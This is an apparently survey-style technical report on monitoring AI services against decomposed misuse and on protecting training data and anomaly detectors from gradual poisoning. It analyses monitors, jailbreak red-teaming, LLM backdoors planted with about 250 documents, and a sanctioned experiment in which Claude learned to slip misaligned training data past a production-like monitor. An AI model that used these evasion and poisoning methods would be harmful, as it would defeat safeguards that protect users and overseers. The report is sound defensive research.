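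Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then assigns the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from. When enough moderately suspicious requests gather in a cluster, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the current one. The monitor is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of clusters instead of every earlier request. It added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

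The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among ordinary coding and web sessions. With ten times as much benign traffic as attack traffic, the monitor caught 81 to 87% of campaigns while refusing something in 2.4 to 3.1% of benign conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% at a similar rate of false refusals. With 100 times as much benign traffic, the first monitor caught 66% and the single-conversation monitor caught 55%, both with false refusals in 1.47% of benign conversations.

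These gains are useful but not enough to stop a persistent attacker. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but a real attacker could send the refused request again. The monitor's advantage also narrowed as benign traffic grew, and real services have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them.

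Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that one attack could be split across several neighboring clusters, which delayed its review, and that ambiguous old requests could stay in a cluster and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems.

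The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under different user IDs. A search like UK AISI's, which sent hundreds of thousands of related queries, would therefore give such a monitor far more evidence than a single well-chosen request. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still hide part of the attack.

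### What the service's log cannot reveal

Sun and colleagues ask whether better monitoring could ever solve the problem. They distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group contains the requests that the service can connect through account details, timing or anything else it records. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers reach the same person. One attacker may use several linkable groups and combine the answers where the service can't observe it.

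Because this pooling is hidden, the log can be identical whether three accounts belong to strangers or to one attacker. Sun and colleagues prove that further analysis of the same log can't tell these cases apart, so the defender needs information from outside it. Better embeddings, summaries and drafts of the model's answers may show more clearly what each request is for, but they would be the same in both cases.

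They then calculate the best that any defender could do without such information. The defender in their model recognizes perfectly which piece each request would supply, remembers everything and has unlimited computing power. The attacker makes one attempt at each piece, and nothing visible distinguishes that attempt from ordinary users' requests for the same piece. The lowest achievable attack success rate on the least protected task is then:

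ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of ordinary requests that the defender is willing to block during a campaign. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Blocking one necessary piece stops a task, so the defender chooses the piece with the fewest ordinary requests. D is the sum of those request counts over all the tasks.

For example, suppose there are two harmful tasks. One needs two pieces that 3 and 10 ordinary users also request, and the other needs two different pieces that 7 and 20 request. The defender can stop both tasks by blocking the less popular piece of each, so D = 3 + 7 = 10. If the defender will block only 2 ordinary requests on average, the best it can do is block those two pieces in a randomly chosen 20% of campaigns, so the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. If the company allows false blocks on only 1% of the 40 ordinary requests, B is 0.4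 and the attacker succeeds 96% of the time.

Sun and colleagues' benchmark has 11,393 ordinary requests for pieces that attackers also need. Stopping every attack task would mean blocking 1,998 of those requests, or 17.5%. If the defender can block only 1% of them, the attacker's calculated success rate is about 94%, even against an ideal defender.

The defender does much better if ordinary users are recognizable. If the people who request a certain piece are established customers who ask for it regularly, and the attacker uses a new account, the defender can serve the established customers and refuse newcomers. In the most favorable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of ordinary requests. The same monitor, interpreting each request in the same way, can therefore be nearly useless or highly effective, depending on how ordinary customers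 use the service.

### How retries remove the advantage

The favorable result holds only if the attacker tries each piece once. The table below shows how the best achievable result changes with more attempts when the defender may block at most 1% of the ordinary requests for those pieces. The top row, calculated for this report, uses the retry formula that Sun and colleagues derive. The middle row shows the median over many random groupings of ordinary users.

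| How ordinary users appear to the service | Attack success, 1 attempt per piece | Attack success, up to 16 attempts per piece |
|---|---|---|
| As a new, unlinked identity each time | 94% | 99.6% |
| In randomly generated groups | 80% | 98.8% |
| As established, recognizable groups | 0% | 92% |

In the bottom row, a single retry raises the attacker's success from 0% to 37%. This happens because a defender who must limit false blocks can prevent less when people retry. To withhold a piece from someone who will ask 16 times, the defender has to refuse all 16 requests. An ordinary user caught by the same rule also asks 16 times, and each refusal counts toward the 1% limit on false blocks.

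Part of this effect comes from how the limit counts refusals. If a company instead counts each ordinary user once, and only if that user never gets an answer, the best achievable success rate doesn't change with the number of retries. With a 1% limit in the top row, it would stay at about 94%. To achieve this, the defender must decide whether to withhold a piece and not change that decision.

A defense does much worse if each retry has a new chance of succeeding. By the earlier product formula, the attacker's chance of collecting every piece approaches 100% as the number of tries increases, unless there is at least one piece the defender never releases.

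Attackers can also learn which requests get through. The attacker mentioned earlier, who learned only from "allow" and "block" decisions, reached 99.4%, almost as high as the 99.8% reached by an attacker who knew the probabilities of release in advance. The defenses stayed fixed during this test, so it doesn't show what would happen if the company were learning too. But the company learns much less from the same decisions, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or a customer.

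### Testing ten policies

Sun and colleagues compared real monitors with the ideal one, starting with 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks that they ran only in an isolated environment. They kept a task if commercial models refused it outright, a weaker model without safeguards couldn't complete it, and the protected service supplied each piece when asked separately. They also checked that the pieces worked together. After they required at least ten ordinary requests for every piece, 91 tasks with a total of 365 pieces remained.

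The ordinary requests asked for the same working code in harmless contexts, and the researchers ran each answer to confirm that it did the same job. Each policy could block at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The ten policies included one with no defense and one with perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplied. The table shows six of them, tested with one attempt per piece.

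| Policy | Attack success | Matched ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges a running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| A model compares requests with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| A program matches requests to known pieces and tracks which it has released | 93.9% | 1.42% |
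| Perfect knowledge of the pieces, with all accounts treated as one | 0% | 22.3% |

The best policy that stayed within both limits stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. The last policy stopped every attack, but it blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests because it treated all customers as a single attacker. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no ordinary requests, but an attacker with fresh accounts always succeeded.

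Retries helped the attacker here too. On task types the defenses had not seen, with the highest density of matched requests, attacks against every policy within the limits succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and 100% with two. In a deliberately easy setup, the program that tracks released pieces stopped every attack on the first attempt, but one retry raised the attacker's success rate to 98.9%.

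Most of the monitors were very good at telling requests for the pieces from unrelated traffic, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, so misunderstanding the requests was not the main reason they failed. Several also scored well at telling attackers' requests from ordinary requests for the same pieces, but only because all the ordinary requests began with the same 162 characters, left over from the way the researchers had generated the data. Without that opening, the scores fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing. Anyone who evaluates a monitor on generated data should check for this kind of clue, since a monitor that relies on it would score well in the test but fail in use.

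### How far the result applies

Sun and colleagues' central assumption is that the attacker's requests look just like ordinary ones. They built this into the experiment by rotating which of the matched requests counted as the attacker's. This is the right test for a guarantee, because an attacker is free to copy ordinary requests, but it doesn't measure how closely real attackers copy them. The testers who attacked the clustering monitor knew exactly how it worked and still left traces by reusing their prompts.

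The number of ordinary users who want the same pieces also matters, and the experiment set that number artificially. With only one matched request for each of the attacker's, the policy based on a running summary held attack success to 40% with one attempt, but success rose to 84% with five. A company may therefore be able to protect a task if one of its pieces is so specialized that almost nobody else asks for it, which makes D small in the formula. Public data don't show how common such pieces are, or how often separate accounts pool their answers.

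The tasks were also synthetic and covered only programming for cyberattacks. Each monitor's measured performance may depend on that subject, though the theorems don't.

These differences help explain why Brown, Bhargav and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about clustering. Their benign traffic was general coding and web sessions, not requests for the pieces an attacker would seek, so the subject of a request helped reveal an attack. They accepted false refusals in at least 1.47% of benign conversations, more than either limit that Sun and colleagues set, and they counted a campaign as caught after one refusal. The version of their monitor that blocked nothing had been adapted and ran under tighter limits, so it doesn't refute the original result. A company could reasonably expect a clustering monitor to catch many careless attackers, but it shouldn't claim that the monitor limits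 what a careful one can obtain.

### What would restore protection

For comparison, Sun and colleagues included a defender that could see which answers reached the same person. It stopped every attack without blocking any ordinary requests, because it refused only the piece that would have completed a task. No real company has this information, but a defense can get closer to it with better evidence about who is behind each account, which could come from payment records, verified credentials or a customer's reputation.

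Verifying ordinary customers can help even if attackers stay anonymous. If most people with a legitimate need for a sensitive piece are verified professionals, the company can refuse it to newcomers while turning away few legitimate users. This defense matches the bottom row of the retry table, where one attempt fails but 16 usually succeed, so the company must also make each new identity expensive, at the prices discussed under bans, or limit how often a newcomer can ask.

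A company can also control how people use the answers. For example, if a customer wants to test the security of its own network, the service could run the test in a restricted environment, on systems the customer has proved it owns, and return a report instead of the attack code. An attacker would then have fewer pieces to combine elsewhere. This only works for tasks the service can carry out itself, because it can't control how people use an answer after delivering it as text. It would also frustrate customers who need the code.

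### Scoring the risk of an account

A company that can link requests to an account can combine several weak signs into one estimate of risk. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and each warning sign appears on half of attackers' accounts but only 1% of ordinary ones. If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 50. The chance is 0.5% after one sign, 20% after two, and 93% after three.

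If there is a 20% chance that an account belongs to an attacker, banning it would be wrong four times out of five, but the company might reasonably refuse a wider range of risky requests from it. OpenAI takes this approach with its Astra model, which it trained to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). For the same users, OpenAI also expanded the context its monitoring systems consider, and it says it improved how its safeguards handle information from other conversations.

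OpenAI applies a similar idea outside cybersecurity. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help the model notice risk emerging over time when people may be in distress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations, and tests it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. These users usually have no reason to hide behind several accounts, so linking their conversations is much easier than linking a determined attacker's.

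The announcements about Astra's cyber safeguards don't say how often the monitoring catches attackers or flags customers by mistake. OpenAI expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for defensive security work. Risk scores could easily make this friction worse for some customers, because the warning signs behind the scores aren't independent. A professional security tester may show all three signs in a normal week, and the calculation above would then give a 93% chance that the tester is an attacker.

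An attacker can also spread the signs across accounts. Three signs on one account give a 93% chance that it belongs to an attacker, but if each sign appears on a separate, unlinked account, the chance for each account is only 0.5%. A company could treat all new accounts as high risk until they build up a record. Attackers would then have to maintain accounts for longer before using them, but every new customer would start with a more restrictive service.

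## Protecting training data from repeated poisoning

Filters, bans and monitors act on requests to a finished model, but an attacker can also plant examples in the data used to train it. A blocked jailbreak gives the attacker at most some information, whereas a poisoned example that gets into a dataset usually stays there, and later ones add to it. A useful guarantee against poisoning therefore has to cover everything the attacker has planted since the company began collecting data.

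### What a certificate promises

A poisoning certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction for one particular input won't change if an attacker adds or removes up to a given number of training examples. The prediction may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such certificates by dividing the data and taking a vote:

1. Assign every training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
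2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, and the winner's lead shrinks by two. So:

certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 1,000 models vote 620 to 380, the lead is 240, and an attacker can insert up to 120 examples without changing the answer (119 if a tie would go to the runner-up). Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one. Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version from one part and may put the new one in another.

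The proof covers every possible choice of 120 examples, so it holds no matter how much the attacker knows or how often they have studied the model's answers. In this respect the certificate is much stronger than the test results for jailbreak filters, which hold only for the attacks that someone tried. An attacker can get past the certificate only by planting more than 120 examples.

### How a slow attacker outruns it

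Suppose the attacker plants 10 poisoned examples a month, and the company retrains every month on everything it has collected. If the clean models' votes stay at 620 to 380, the certificate still holds after 12 months, when the dataset contains 120 poisoned examples. It lapses in the 13th month, when the total reaches 130.

The attack may still fail at that point, because 121 examples are enough only if each one lands in a different part whose model had voted for the winner and turns that model toward the runner-up. Levine and Feizi assign an image to a part by adding up its pixel values, so an attacker could choose the part by adjusting the pixels. If a secret rule scattered examples at random, the attacker would need about 220, because some would land in parts that were already corrupted or had already voted for the runner-up. That would delay the attack by about nine months.

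Clean data also arrives during the year, which helps if the company uses it to create more parts of the same size. In this example, the certificate is 12% of the number of parts, as long as the votes split in the same proportions. To keep pace with the attacker, the company would need to raise the certificate by another 120 in a year. That would take another 1,000 parts, doubling the dataset. If the dataset grew by only 10%, the certificate would rise from 120 to 132.

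A cleverer method may not do much better than partition and vote. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Raising the limit by a constant factor can still matter a lot in practice, but it wouldn't stop a steady attacker from eventually exceeding it.

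Harder tasks have much smaller certificates, as Levine and Feizi's results on three image collections show.

| Task and size of training set | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions tolerated on at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
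| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object, 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object, 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object, 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None (under half correct even without an attack) |

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k parts, but leaves each model with less data. With 1,000 parts, each photograph classifier learned from about 50 photographs and was right only 23% of the time. An attacker who planted 10 photographs a month would exceed the nine-photograph certificate in the first month.

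Levine and Feizi get better results against an attacker who can only change labels. In this version of their method, every model learns from all the photographs but sees the labels for only one part of them. With 1,000 parts, the method was 89% accurate, and it tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the photographs it classified. A company that takes its own photographs and pays strangers to label them could reasonably use this version. It gives no guarantee if the strangers can also submit photographs.

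### Why a percentage is a misleading budget

Researchers often state a poisoning budget as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), 0.1% is 260 million tokens. An attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of typical length to reach that amount. If an attack needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

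For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and the others on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

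The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. A developer who tested the small model and treated 0.0035% as the danger level would allow about 5,400 poisoned documents in the large one, over 20 times as many as the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the poison's smaller share of the data.

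They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A patient attacker could spread 250 documents over five years by posting about one a week. This would be harder to notice than posting them all in one day, but the documents would reach the model in much the same way because developers normally shuffle their training data.

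The number 250 shouldn't be treated as a general safety threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a subtler one may take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models go through before release. They did find that a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, slowly weakened when the model was trained further on clean text. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current model, so applying the result to the largest ones is an extrapolation.

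In principle, partition and vote would make a larger dataset safer again, since its guaranteed protection against poisoning grows with the number of parts. But it is hard to apply to a language model, because dividing the text among 1,000 models would make each of them far weaker, and open-ended writing has no short list of answers for them to vote on.

### Limiting when the poisoning happens

Any budget based on the number of examples is weak where extra examples cost almost nothing. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting the attacker's time instead. They give each training example a birth date, the time when it became available for collection, and measure an attack in two ways:

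earliness = date when data collection ended − date of the first poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned example − date of the first + 1

If an attacker plants poisoned examples from March to May and the company stops collecting data in August, the attack's duration is three months and its earliness is six. A classifier is temporally robust if no attack within a stated earliness or duration can change its answer, however many examples are poisoned.

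Wang and Feizi's defense, temporal aggregation, resembles partition and vote but divides the data by date. In the simplest version, the company trains a new model each month on that month's data and takes a majority vote of, say, the latest 24 models. Even an attacker who adds a large amount of poisoned data in one month can corrupt only that month's model.

Suppose the 24 models vote 18 to 6, with the dissenting votes spread evenly over the two years. An attack lasting eight months can corrupt eight models. The other 16 split 12 to 4, so if all eight corrupted models join the minority, the vote is tied 12–12. If ties go to the original winner, the answer withstands eight months of unlimited poisoning. Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than 12 months.

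Wang and Feizi tested the method by sorting HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the predictions stayed the same under any attack that began at most 8 to 11 months before collection ended, or that lasted at most 6 to 9 months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, though accuracy was modest to begin with, at about 54% for a single model trained on the latest month.

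The company can train each model on several months of data, but then one poisoned month affects several models. If each model covers 12 months, one poisoned month can affect 12 of the 24 models.

The table below compares the two defenses, using the 620-to-380 vote for partition and vote and the 18-to-6 vote for temporal aggregation.

| Attack | Poisoned examples in total | Partition and vote (limit: 120 examples) | Temporal aggregation (limit: 8 months) |
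|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a month for 6 months | 60 | Holds | Holds |
| 10,000 in one month | 10,000 | Lapses | Holds |
| 5 a month for 18 months | 90 | Holds | Lapses |
| 10 a month for 18 months | 180 | Lapses | Lapses |

Temporal aggregation is much better against a sudden flood, but a slow attacker can exceed its limit with very few examples. In the worst case, seven examples, each in a different month and spread over more than eight months, would be enough to change the 18-to-6 vote. This is unlikely for the headlines, because each month had about 2,700 examples and one more would rarely change a model's answer. The method also drops old models from the vote, so poison from three years ago has no effect on the latest 24 monthly models, whereas it would still count in a dataset that only grows.

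The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't set the birth dates directly. A company can ensure this by using the date it first saw each item, but if it buys an archive covering ten years, everything in the archive gets the same date. Publication dates on other people's websites preserve more history, but attackers may be able to backdate them. Wang and Feizi's proof also doesn't cover the pretrained language model that turned each headline into numbers. All 24 classifiers used the same one, so an attacker who had poisoned its training data could have affected every vote.

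Time is still a sensible thing to limit, because an attacker can buy another 1,000 accounts in an afternoon but can't go back and start earlier. The method mainly fails against attackers who started a year in advance.

### An attacker who watches the model learn

Some systems update continuously from new data, such as users' ratings of answers. An attacker can then watch each update and use it to choose the next poisoned example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides a certificate for this case, even when the attacker sees the model's parameters at every step. The certificate assumes that each new data point has the same fixed chance, ε, of coming from the attacker, and that the attacker must choose poisoned points from a limited set of allowed values.

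Repeated poisoning can have a limited effect even if it never ends. For example, a system might estimate an average rating by moving its estimate 1% of the way toward each new rating. Suppose the true average is 0 and 2% of ratings come from an attacker, who can submit any value up to 10. In the long run, the attacker can raise the expected estimate to at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, because the influence of old ratings fades as new ones arrive.

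For more complicated systems, Bose and colleagues treat the attack as a sequence of moves. The model's parameters, θ, are the current position, and the poisoned data point, z, is the attacker's move. They choose a function λ that assigns a number to each position, then prove that:

long-run average loss ≤ the largest possible value of [loss(θ) + expected λ(next θ) − λ(θ)]

The maximum is over every position θ and every allowed move z. Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so adding them to the loss leaves its average unchanged. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the maximum is an upper bound on the average loss. Any suitable λ gives a valid bound, so the researchers search for one that makes the bound as low as possible.

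Bose and colleagues worked out their certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than a language model. On image data with 1 to 5% of the examples poisoned, none of the three attacks they tried did more damage than the certified bound. This doesn't show how close the bound is to what the best attacker could achieve. The certificates also helped in choosing settings, since a poorly chosen learning rate or penalty on large parameters left the classifier noticeably more vulnerable. They also applied the method to a simple model that predicts how helpful people will find an answer, the kind of model developers use when they train assistants on human feedback.

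A patient attacker could break several of the assumptions. The most vulnerable is the fixed chance ε, because the attacker can raise it by opening more accounts. In the rating example, doubling the attacker's share from 2% to 4% doubles the possible shift to 0.4. The attacker could also save up ratings and submit them together. An attacker who supplies all the data on two days out of 100 still averages a 2% share, but the certificate doesn't cover that case.

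The bound also applies only to the long-run average. A model could perform well on 99 days out of 100, perform very badly on the day that matters to the attacker, and still stay within the bound. This may be acceptable for a system that ranks restaurants, but it gives little protection to one that approves payments.

### Screening data one batch at a time

Most developers rely more on screening than on certificates. In screening, a program or another model inspects training data and removes anything that looks harmful. This makes an attack harder. If a screen removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the dataset has to submit about 25,000. But if the attacker learns to write documents that pass half the time, 500 are enough.

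Practice can help an attacker get poisoned data past a monitor. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training data that would teach misaligned behavior to a small model used only for research. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practice against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play.

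The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. The monitor is one of several defenses at Anthropic, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Outside attackers would usually get less feedback, since a website's owner doesn't normally learn whether a developer removed a page from its training data. But they could practice privately if the developer used a published filter, or one similar enough to a filter they could run themselves. A data filter's success rate on a fixed set of poisoned data is therefore as weak a guarantee as a jailbreak filter's success rate on a static attack.

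Another weakness of screening each batch separately is that clean data can make poisoned data more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but they were generated by another copy of the model that had been instructed to answer only in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, generated without the German instruction or any mention of Michael, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

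Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and even with 20 times as many of these lists, the model used German in at most 4% of its answers. Clarke and colleagues think the effect comes from the contrast between the clean and poisoned lists. The name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model tends to associate the hidden trait with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation for the trait. They saw similar effects in an image classifier and in a model trained on examples of cheating at tasks. The cheating-trained model's misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the instruction that had accompanied the cheating examples.

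A developer who tested the poisoned batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. The attacker may not need to supply the clean data, because the developer might collect it anyway. So a certificate or test result for last year's dataset doesn't apply to this year's, even if all the new data is clean.

We don't yet know how common this is. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, using poisoned data they made themselves, and they didn't study the initial training on web text. Clean data about unrelated tasks usually had little or no effect. They also describe earlier studies in which dilution protected the model. In one, poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request. Developers can't assume that clean data will weaken poison or strengthen it, so the safest approach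 is to test the exact mixture that will train the model.

### Choices for companies that collect data

A company that keeps provenance records can count the accounts, sources and months behind its training data, even though it can't count poisoned examples it hasn't recognized. For each item, the records should include where it came from, who contributed it, when the company first saw it and which models have trained on it. The dates support a guarantee like Wang and Feizi's. If one of a contributor's examples turns out to be malicious, the other records let the company find everything else that contributor has supplied.

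These records are probably better kept separate from the text the model reads. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as unique templates, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this, but the reasoning is plausible because a label that appears only on poisoned examples could become the trigger.

Holding new data for a few months before training on it gives the company time to find poisoned items. If reviewers, users and website editors together find 10% of the remaining poisoned items each month, they will find 47% during a six-month delay and 72% during a 12-month delay. The delay works best against attackers who rely on a brief change, such as vandalism on a public website that editors will soon reverse. It does little against material that nobody would report, because the attacker can wait until the delay ends.

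Delay also makes the data older, and how much that matters depends on the subject. In Wang and Feizi's test on headlines, a model trained on only the latest month classified 59% of world news correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel headlines, the 12-month model did better, with 62% compared with 52%. A company could therefore use a long delay for slow-changing material and a shorter one, with closer checks, for news.

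Capping how many documents each contributor can submit limits how fast poison can build up, but an attacker can pose as many contributors, as Wang and Feizi point out. With a cap of 10 documents a month, one account needs 25 months to place 250 poisoned documents, while 25 accounts can do it in one month. A lifetime cap is stronger against a patient attacker because it never resets. With a lifetime cap of five documents, the attacker needs 50 accounts to place the same 250, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to obtain.

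A company that uses partition and vote can make the guarantee cover contributors rather than individual examples by putting everything from one account into the same part. The 620-to-380 vote then withstands 120 malicious accounts, however many examples each one supplies. The parts may become uneven if a few contributors supply most of the data. The method is also difficult to apply to web text, where one site may have thousands of authors. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, and treating Wikipedia as a single contributor would put the altered text in the same part as the work of its honest editors.

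Finally, a company can re-screen old data, which reduces the total number of poisoned examples instead of only slowing its growth. Suppose an attacker plants 10 examples a month and each screening removes half of the poison. With one screening a year, the total eventually reaches about 240 just before each screening, twice the certificate's limit of 120. With a screening every three months, it never exceeds 60.

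That calculation assumes that each screening has a new chance of finding what the last one missed. The same program will usually miss the same poisoned documents each time, and those will keep accumulating. Re-screening is most useful when something has changed, such as when the company has a better detector, has caught a contributor submitting poisoned data, or is about to combine the old data with a new batch. A screen that learns what is normal from the data it has already accepted may even get worse over time, as anomaly detectors can. Deleting a poisoned example doesn't fix models already trained on it, so the company still has to retrain or otherwise repair them.

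## Keeping anomaly detectors from being shifted gradually

Poisoned data can change what an anomaly detector treats as normal. These detectors learn only from normal activity, so they can catch new kinds of attacks. But normal activity changes as customers arrive and products launch, so a company has to keep updating its detector, usually with traffic that nobody has checked. A patient attacker can send slightly unusual traffic, wait for the detector to learn to treat it as normal, and then send traffic that is a little more unusual.

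### A detector that follows the average

A simple detector turns each request into a list of numbers and treats the list as a point in space. It keeps the average of past points and flags any new point farther than r from that average. Each point it accepts updates the average.

The detector accepts only points within r of the current average, so an attacker who wants to send a request 4r away must first move the average 3r toward it. The attacker's best move is always to send a point just inside the limit, in the direction of the target. How far each point moves the average depends on how the detector updates.

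If the detector starts with 1,000 points and never forgets any, the first attack point is one of 1,001 and moves the average by r/1,001. The next moves it by r/1,002, and so on. After i attack points:

shift = r × [1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + i)] ≈ r × ln(1 + i/1,000)

A shift of 3r therefore takes 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000 points.

A detector that weights all its past data equally adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. A company may therefore prefer to give every new point a fixed weight of 1/1,000. Each attack point at distance r from the average then moves the average by r/1,000, so an attacker needs 3,000 points to move it by 3r in one direction.

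Both calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the traffic during the attack. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share v and that honest traffic stays centered where it was. Once the average has moved a distance d, each attack point pushes it forward by r/1,000, and each honest point pulls it back by d/1,000 on average. So:

expected movement per point = [v × r − (1 − v) × d] / 1,000

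The average stops moving once the attacker has shifted it by d = vr/(1 − v), where v is the attacker's share of the traffic. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can shift it by about 0.053r. The attacker achieves 94% of that shift within the first 3,000 points of total traffic and gains almost nothing afterward, however long the attack lasts.

This guarantee is much stronger than the other two, but, like the certificate for the rating system, it doesn't cover an attacker who saves up requests and sends them together. At a service that receives 20,000 requests a day, an attacker who sent 5% of them in one uninterrupted burst would shift the average by a full r. The company therefore has to enforce the limit over the detector's memory, which here is roughly the last 1,000 points.

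### Bounds and real exploits

Nelson and Joseph derived the bound for a detector that never forgets in 2006. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, also gives a version for a detector that retrains only T times during the attack. To shift the average of N points by D × r, the attacker needs at least:

N × [(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

If a detector starts with 1,000 points, an attacker needs about 21,000 attack points to shift its average by 3r when it retrains 52 times, 34,000 when it retrains ten times, and 255,000 when it retrains four times. With three retrainings, the shift is impossible because each one moves the average by less than r.

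Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, derived the results for fixed weights and for a limited share of traffic. They also tested a detector that makes room for each new point by dropping the most similar old one. The attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points sent, even though this rule preserves variety in the data.

Their experiments used 2,950 normal requests to a real web server and 20 types of exploit. The exploits were much closer to normal traffic than in the 3r example, typically only 0.058r to 0.179r beyond the detector's limit. At such short distances, never forgetting old data hardly helps.

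| How the detector updates | Attack points for a shift of 0.18r | Attack points for a shift of 3r |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1,000 points and never forgets | 197 | About 19,000 |
| Gives each new point a weight of 1/1,000 | 180 | 3,000 |
| Same weight, but the attacker supplies only 5% of traffic | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic works better, but the limit has to be low. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. A 5% limit would have stopped all 20 exploits, while a 10% limit would have let five through. They checked this by simulating one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

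The limited-share formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest points. In practice, as the average shifts, some honest points fall outside the limit and the detector rejects them. They no longer pull the average back, so the attacker's effective share rises. Kloft and Laskov (2010) address this in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, the longer version of their paper, by capping false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a set share of honest traffic, the company reloads an earlier safe version and pauses updates. With a 0.5% cap and an attacker who supplies 5% of traffic, the bound rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r.

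To apply the cap, the company has to estimate the false-alarm rate before each update. Kloft and Laskov suggest first holding new data for a period such as 24 hours. The company also needs a way to tell which alarms are false. While updates are paused, the detector can't adapt to legitimate changes, and someone has to restart the updates.

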